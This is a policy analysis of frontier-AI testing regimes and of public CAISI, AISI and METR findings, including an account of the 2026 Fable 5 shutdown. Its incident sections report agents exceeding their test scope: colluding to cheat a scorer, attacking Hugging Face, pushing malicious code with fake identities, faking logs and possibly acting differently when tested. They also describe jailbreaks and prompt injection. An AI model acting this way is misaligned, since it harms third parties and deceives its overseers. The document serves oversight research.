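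Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to start regularly bringing in at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the company's most capable models, the unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, officials could rate the evaluators and randomly assign the best ones.

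A government agency would read all this and could act on any of four grounds:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

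The agency could seek fines, bar the company from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

The ground about time and access would matter most to outside testers. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could do nothing about it. Under this framework, an evaluator in that position could complain, and the agency could hold up the company's next model. But Anthropic doesn't suggest a minimum number of days, so companies and officials would probably argue about how much time is enough.

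The plan is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA certifies a new airliner design before airlines carry passengers on it. Anthropic's framework doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale, and the evaluator's published review would cover a risk report that may appear only twice a year. A dangerous model could be in use for months before the agency had grounds to act. Anthropic lists the blocking power among "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter measure.

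One of its optional safeguards would weaken the link with government testing. Lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and limit it to the four grounds, which are that the company's evaluator lacked time, access, independence or skill. If CAISI then used secret test questions and found that a model could help build a weapon, but the evaluator had found nothing, the agency couldn't act on CAISI's result unless it could show that one of those grounds applied. Letting government testers serve as the evaluator would solve this, and Anthropic would like that to be possible eventually.

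Amodei returned to the subject in November with a set of principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers would delay the model, voluntarily or because the law required it, if they saw signs of trouble.

### A blueprint with government examiners from the start

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), relies much less on private evaluators. ARI thinks no healthy market for them exists yet, so the government should do the examining itself. ARI divides the work into three functions, which it calls standards, assurance and transparency.

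Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards for them, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Technical rules could change as the science improved, but the public's margin of safety could never shrink. Each framework would also have to state when the developer would stop developing or deploying a model, so in many cases the regulator would only be enforcing the company's own written commitment.

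Under ARI's proposal for assurance, government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might later help check compliance, but the government would always judge the framework itself. Some officials would test models while others inspected the company, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can show that a model became dangerous and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the tests.

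**Transparency.** Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their AI research. The reports would include figures an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies would have four business days to tell the government about any important change between reports. ARI singles out this automation as a risk because faster research could make the standards obsolete before the regulator next revises them.

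In an emergency, the law would let certain senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already on the market. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

That test could be difficult to meet. Take the hypothetical model that found a flaw in power-grid software and was due to go on sale on 15 November. If officials halted its release at noon on 14 November, they would have until noon on 17 November to go to court. CAISI's tests would show that the model could attack the grid, but a judge might reasonably ask who was about to use it that way. The government could answer that the NSA knew foreign hackers were already inside a dozen utilities, but to win the case it might have to show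 the judge some of its most sensitive intelligence.

### Britain's missing powers

A committee of British MPs reached a similar view of voluntary testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. Two of them are the lack of legal power to obtain models and the lack of power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

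Filling only one of these gaps would not achieve much. Letting AISI demand a model would make its access more reliable, but would not let anyone stop a release. If ministers could stop a release but AISI couldn't demand the model, they would often have to rely on the company's own account of the danger. The committee also wants companies to provide safety evidence before release, which would put more of the burden of proof on them.

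The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had asked for more in September. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation, and the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

The government has been less definite, and its position has shifted. In January 2025 it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That July, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

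Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 ministers would not support Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but were considering narrower measures on national security risks. Later that month, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Most recently, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

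Ministers can argue that AISI gets what it needs without compulsion. In a Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister praised the institute for engaging with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including Anthropic over Mythos. A legal power would matter most if a company stopped cooperating, but ministers may fear that asking for that power would damage relations with the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

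### The laws in force

The European Union already has much of the power that the British committee wants. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or if it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company has complied. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

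These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. An amendment that summer, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are in a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July.

But the Act doesn't set up routine government tests before release. The AI Office needs a reason to open an evaluation, and by then people may already be using the model. The power to recall a model is also of little use when its weights are open.

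California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. As Anthropic explained when it published its compliance framework, the law made mandatory practices that Anthropic and some other companies already followed voluntarily. The law gives no official the power to demand a model for testing or to stop a release.

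SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in verifying it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to learn before regulating further. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting could expose people to serious harm.

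ARI objects that a company can publish a weak framework and follow it faithfully. Anthropic endorsed the bill but wanted companies to disclose more about their tests. It also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations might miss some powerful models.

No federal law requires testing before release. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. A developer that deployed without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill would not require a model to pass the tests. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it. The June order can't fill this gap in the law, because section 3 does not authorise a preclearance requirement.

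| | Anthropic's framework | ARI's blueprint | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Proposal | In force | In force |
| Who examines models | The developer and an independent evaluator, possibly a government one later | Government examiners, perhaps joined by private firms later | The AI Office or its experts, when they have a reason | The developer |
| Who can stop a release | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | The Commission, within the EU | Nobody |
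| Main limit on that power | Four listed grounds | Evidence of severe and imminent harm | A compliance failure or a serious EU-wide risk | Not applicable |

### Delay and state capacity

David Sacks argued that any AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In his own essay, Amodei complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and predicts that AI will produce so many new drugs that the system will jam. His critics could cite this and ask why an AI regulator would work any faster.

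Neither proposal would automatically delay every release. Under Anthropic's, a company could release its model unless the agency found one of the four violations. ARI's carries more risk of delay. If a company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the company would have to stop developing or deploying the model until they settled the dispute, and the blueprint sets no deadline for settling it. If a model stays at the frontier for about a year, a three-month dispute would use up a quarter of that time. Defenders would also be without a tool for finding flaws in their own software during the dispute, although a regulator could let selected hospitals and utilities use the model while everyone else waited.

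A shortage of qualified staff could make the delays worse. With five developers and five areas of risk, the government examiners ARI proposes would have to complete 25 examinations per cycle. ARI expects the volume of work to be a bigger problem than the examiners' competence. That seems optimistic, because AISI has called the science of evaluation too new for certification, and Khan believes most of what OpenAI's milder plan would require doesn't exist yet.

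Mistakes also do more harm when the tester can stop a release. If CAISI overestimates a danger today, the developer can disagree and release the model anyway. A regulator that overestimated a danger could keep a safe product off the market, and if it underestimated one, customers might think a dangerous model had official approval. Both proposals reduce this second problem because compliance would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits.

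Supporters can answer that the government won't build the capacity until it has a job that requires it. ARI wants the law to provide dedicated funding and special hiring powers, which would help CAISI even if it couldn't block releases. A sensible law would start with the funding, the hiring powers and compulsory access, and until the tests improve, it would let the government stop releases only for the clearest dangers.

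### Political misuse

A president with the power to block models could use it to reward friendly companies and punish hostile ones. Amodei takes this danger seriously. Besides limiting the agency to four listed grounds, Anthropic suggests requiring it to go to court for any remedy and to hold equally capable models to the same standard. ARI's proposal would specify which officials could issue emergency orders, have courts review those orders, and end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

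These limits are tighter than the ones officials work under now. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be an exaggeration, but officials intervened twice in the summer of 2026, once by using export controls against a model Anthropic had already released. A law with published criteria would at least let a company cite those criteria in court.

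It wouldn't stop officials from applying pressure in private, though. A company that depends on government contracts might delay a model after a phone call, and no court would review the request. Even a lawful 72-hour order could do a company lasting damage if it arrived during a major launch or the week of a share sale.

Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds protect small companies from the costs, but successful rivals would outgrow that protection, as they would Hassabis's exemption for start-ups.

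### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Most of the advanced models that worry the British committee come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could forbid British businesses to use a model, but it couldn't stop an American company from selling it elsewhere, and a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. If the company found British rules too burdensome and withdrew, Britain would lose the product and perhaps AISI's early access to it.

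An American regulator would have much more control, since most of the leading developers are American. Sacks objects that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints." Even so, holding back an American model could give defenders time before a foreign model caught up. With six months' warning, utilities could probably fix a flaw in their software. Six months would help much less against a model that could design a pathogen, because, as Anthropic's framework notes, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take years to build.

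Sam Altman's proposed forum would try to solve the problem internationally. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The forum, led by the United States, would certify companies, countries and safety standards, and give those that comply access to models and markets. This incentive would work best on countries that need American models and least well on China, which has its own.

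The IAEA can't stop a country from building a bomb. It reports violations, and the UN Security Council decides what to do about them. Members of Altman's forum could penalize a violator faster by cutting off its access to American models, but they would have to agree to do it.

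## Whether government testers find what others miss

Each of these plans assumes that an outside tester will find something worth acting on. Government testers have found flaws that developers missed, and a few detailed examples are public. It is much harder to show that only a government could have found those flaws.

### Flaws that CAISI and AISI found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and AISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed two weeks later, but it mostly refers readers to the companies' posts. The public therefore knows about these tests mainly from the companies whose products were found to have flaws.

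OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on someone's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the public version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought the product's other protections made these useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an outsider gets an AI agent to follow the wrong instructions.

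The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

This is probably the clearest public case of CAISI catching something a developer had missed. It is a weaker argument for testing before release, because customers already had the product when CAISI attacked it. CAISI found the flaws by combining ordinary cybersecurity with knowledge of AI models, and OpenAI doesn't mention any classified information, so a private firm with expertise in both might have found them too.

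AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the two releases in July and August. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again.

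AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned universal jailbreaks, single methods that get around a safeguard for many different requests, and others mistakes in how OpenAI had configured the product. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Anyone developing a new universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

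OpenAI had also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. It doesn't say how much of this came before AISI's reports, so we can't conclude that AISI found a dozen flaws the other testers had missed. Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access. The number of reports is therefore better evidence of how useful that access was than of how easily a criminal could have found the same flaws.

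Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. CAISI and AISI received versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on the design of the safeguards and the classifiers' scores. They found vulnerabilities before and after deployment, including universal jailbreaks, requests disguised to avoid detection, and prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to mislead a model.

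Anthropic patched the prompt-injection flaws. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, which is a bigger change than anything OpenAI describes. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws there were, how often the attacks worked, or which agency found which flaw.

Anthropic compares government testers with its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Bounties bring in many reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams can spend longer on subtle attacks. Anthropic also says governments have expertise in intelligence analysis. None of its examples clearly depends on secret information, but a company would be unlikely to describe one that did in a blog post.

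### AISI's hacking tests of Mythos Preview

In 2026, AISI published much fuller results on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture-the-flag, a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

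The second kind uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

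Mythos Preview's performance was more uneven than its average suggests. It completed about 220 steps across ten attempts. The three successes account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18 each. In a typical failure, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average, so a single trial would most likely have made the two models look similar.

Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the equipment. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once given access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended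 one.

AISI doesn't state its terms of access or report any change that Anthropic made because of these results. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release. So AISI mostly confirmed a danger that the developer already recognised.

The confirmation was still useful, because AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and can run the same tests on rival companies' models. A developer would struggle to test competitors' models before their release. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year.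 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Someone deciding how soon hospitals must update their software would find this trend data more useful than a score for one model.

### AISI's own accident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one in a routine test, and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

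AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so these percentages are poor estimates of how often a fresh agent would misbehave. AISI hasn't found any resulting harm outside the test.

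AISI had left internet access on and turned the companies' cyber filters off to see the most the models could do. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. But the agent also broke the limits in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

A tester who saw only the filtered public product might well have missed this behaviour, but AISI wasn't looking for it. General security monitoring raised the alert three days after the behaviour started on 25 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It has also asked METR, a private assessor, to review the incident.

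### What METR saw inside OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had happened earlier that month during an internal test at OpenAI. After a six-day visit by METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explained what the agents had been doing and why.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

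The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which they already had a way to produce. In their reasoning, they worried that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't built that check.

This explanation depended on access that pre-release testers rarely get. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 full records of the agents' actions and private reasoning, plus the messages they had exchanged, and nine of its researchers answered questions. Some OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. CAISI could have tested one of those models for weeks without learning that OpenAI staff had noticed this behaviour.

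The investigation also had large gaps. OpenAI set the scope, which left out its planned fixes and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own computers, so the report can't show whether the company repaired the underlying problem. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit they tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

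The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators analysed them with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents had sometimes lied. Agents in the original incident had also faked parts of about 7% of the records, in small, mostly obvious tests of ways to disguise a command. A government team would have faced the same problems with this much material.

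Private assessors can also help by asking for documents. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching roughly 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. They might not have found it without METR's investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

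### METR's light and deep reviews of Anthropic

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what assessors can do with a document alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR didn't change its conclusions before publishing.

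METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It had less faith in the company's safeguards and alignment training, so a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic's methods stayed the same. But the reviewers couldn't inspect the underlying records or question staff as an embedded assessor might.

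Two later reviews, published on 5 November, drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's 15 July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A tester with only the model could measure how well it did research tasks, but would have trouble finding out how much it was speeding up the company's work.

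METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied heavily on the redacted evidence.

| Work | What the testers had | What they could establish | What they couldn't |
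|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and AISI, 2025 | Models without safeguards, prototypes, internal rules | Whether expert attackers could defeat the biological safeguards | How OpenAI's agents behaved in unrelated internal work |
| AISI on Mythos Preview | The model and AISI's own cyber tests | How far the model got compared with other models | Whether it could beat active defenders |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI | Records of agents' reasoning, messages and staff interviews | How the Hugging Face attack developed | Whether OpenAI's fixes would work |
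| Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report | Whether its argument was convincing | Whether the underlying evidence was accurate or complete |
| METR in November | The private report and extensive internal data | Whether Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold | How the finding applied to models after 15 July |

Government and non-government testers sometimes observe related problems. In AISI's July test, an agent invited other agents to work with it, less than three weeks after OpenAI's agents had started organising on their message board. AISI saw a few cases, involving several companies' models, in its own test environment, where it could stop the runs. METR saw the behaviour on a far larger scale in one company's records, after the damage had occurred. Reading both reports makes it harder to attribute the behaviour in either to a single badly designed test.

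### A result that goes out of date

A longer visit can give testers a broader range of evidence. METR's team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On its first two visits, it worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, some of which they already had. A fixed two-day visit would have ended before the investigators received most of their evidence. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

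A model can change while testers are writing up their results. In mid-May, about a month after Mythos Preview's launch, AISI reported on a newer version that finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to Shah. That is twice the earlier version's success rate, but with so few attempts, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The new version also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before.

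If AISI had certified in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete the industrial attack, the certificate would have been wrong within weeks. Officials could ask developers to submit every significant new version, but someone would have to decide which changes were significant, and the officials would need enough staff to keep retesting the same model.

Safeguards can fail unnoticed after a pre-release test. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Even the best testers can't catch a gap that opens after their test. OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from their 2025 work that repeated testing finds more than a single evaluation does.

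Deep reviews by private assessors go out of date too. METR published its November reviews 113 days after the cutoff for models covered in Anthropic's risk report. The reviews could influence how Anthropic tests its next models, but they came too late to help anyone decide whether to use the July models.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. Testers could then report that it is safe when it has only avoided misbehaving in front of them. A model might also do something reckless because it mistakes a real system for part of an exercise.

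AISI's evidence is mixed, and it can't yet say when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it treated the situation as fictional. In the four incidents Anthropic described, its testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had accidentally connected it. Some of Claude's behaviour in those incidents may therefore reflect this false information more than a willingness to attack a company it knew was real.

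Even testers with access to the same models can disagree about why a model behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. A hospital about to use one of these models would be reassured if the cause was better training, but would have reason to delay if the models had noticed the test.

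Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe". More realistic tests might help, and one way to make them is to let the model use the live internet. But AISI is restricting internet access because of what happened in July, so it will have to imitate more of the internet inside its test system, and a model may more easily recognise the imitation as a test.

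### Risks that come before a release

The biggest limit of pre-release testing is that a model can do damage while its developer is still using or testing it internally. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to turn into a product. Nearly all the others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had turned off its cyber filters for the test.

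A review tied to release would not have prevented the break-in. The June order's access period ends on the date the developer gives a model to trusted partners, and OpenAI had no such date for its research model. Even thorough testing of Sol by CAISI before its release wouldn't have fixed the impossible tasks in ExploitGym or the systems that let the agents communicate. CAISI might have warned OpenAI that Sol would break rules, but OpenAI would have had to apply the warning to its own research.

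AISI works with developers to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. It could pursue both aims by testing models that companies use only internally, but the companies would have to tell it that those models exist. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2.

For the risk of misaligned models, METR (2026) considers regular assessment of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. METR had already tried this in a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

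But OpenAI took part in that pilot, which covered the four weeks to 16 March, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. The unauthorised message boards its researchers described dated from at least May, so an assessor who finished in March might have seen none of them. Regular reviews can cover internal models that release tests leave out, but they can also miss what happens between them. Monitoring agents while they work, and giving somebody the authority to stop them, would be more likely to prevent another attack.

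### What a fair comparison would need

The published examples are too selective to show which kind of tester finds more. Most government results are unpublished, and a reported halt to CAISI's public reports makes its record harder to judge. Companies have a reason to write about flaws they fixed quickly and to leave out disagreements they lost or ignored. An unpublished CAISI finding may have been more important than anything in this section, or it may have added nothing to a developer's own tests.

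No published study seems to have compared government and private testers on the same model. AISI's cyber scores and METR's account of a break-in concern different questions, so comparing how much each tester found makes no sense. Outsiders also can't credit government testers with every fix that followed their work, because a developer's own staff might have found some of the same flaws a week later.

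A developer could arrange a better comparison by giving AISI and a private assessor the same model, the same access and three weeks of testing, and keeping them from sharing results. If AISI found 12 flaws and the private assessor found 10, with six on both lists, they would have found 16 different flaws in total, six of which only AISI found.

The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams had missed. If the teams worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20, which leaves about four undiscovered. But both teams would tend to find the easy flaws, so the true number left would probably be higher. The developer would have to count serious flaws separately, because one way to help build a pathogen matters more than several minor software faults. If CAISI took AISI's place and used classified test questions,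 someone with a security clearance would have to compare the lists.

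## Whether voluntary access stays voluntary

Nearly all the government testing described so far depended on a company's consent. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to shut off two new models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back another. Officials still call early access voluntary, but it is now less clear whether a developer could refuse.

### Anthropic shuts off Fable 5

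On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against requests for help with hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had also told officials several times when it planned to launch, and they didn't object.

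The trouble came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, explains that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

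The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

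Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models also had. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in later tests of this claim, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

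Some outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the researchers had asked the model the kinds of questions network defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose.

The government may have known more than the Amazon report contained. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to the model. That would be a much better reason for urgency than the Amazon report. But Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with it, and no evidence for the suspicion is public.

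### How the two models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable for a few more days, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models.

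Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's testers thought well of safeguards that its Secretary had judged too weak two weeks earlier. CAISI hasn't published its own account.

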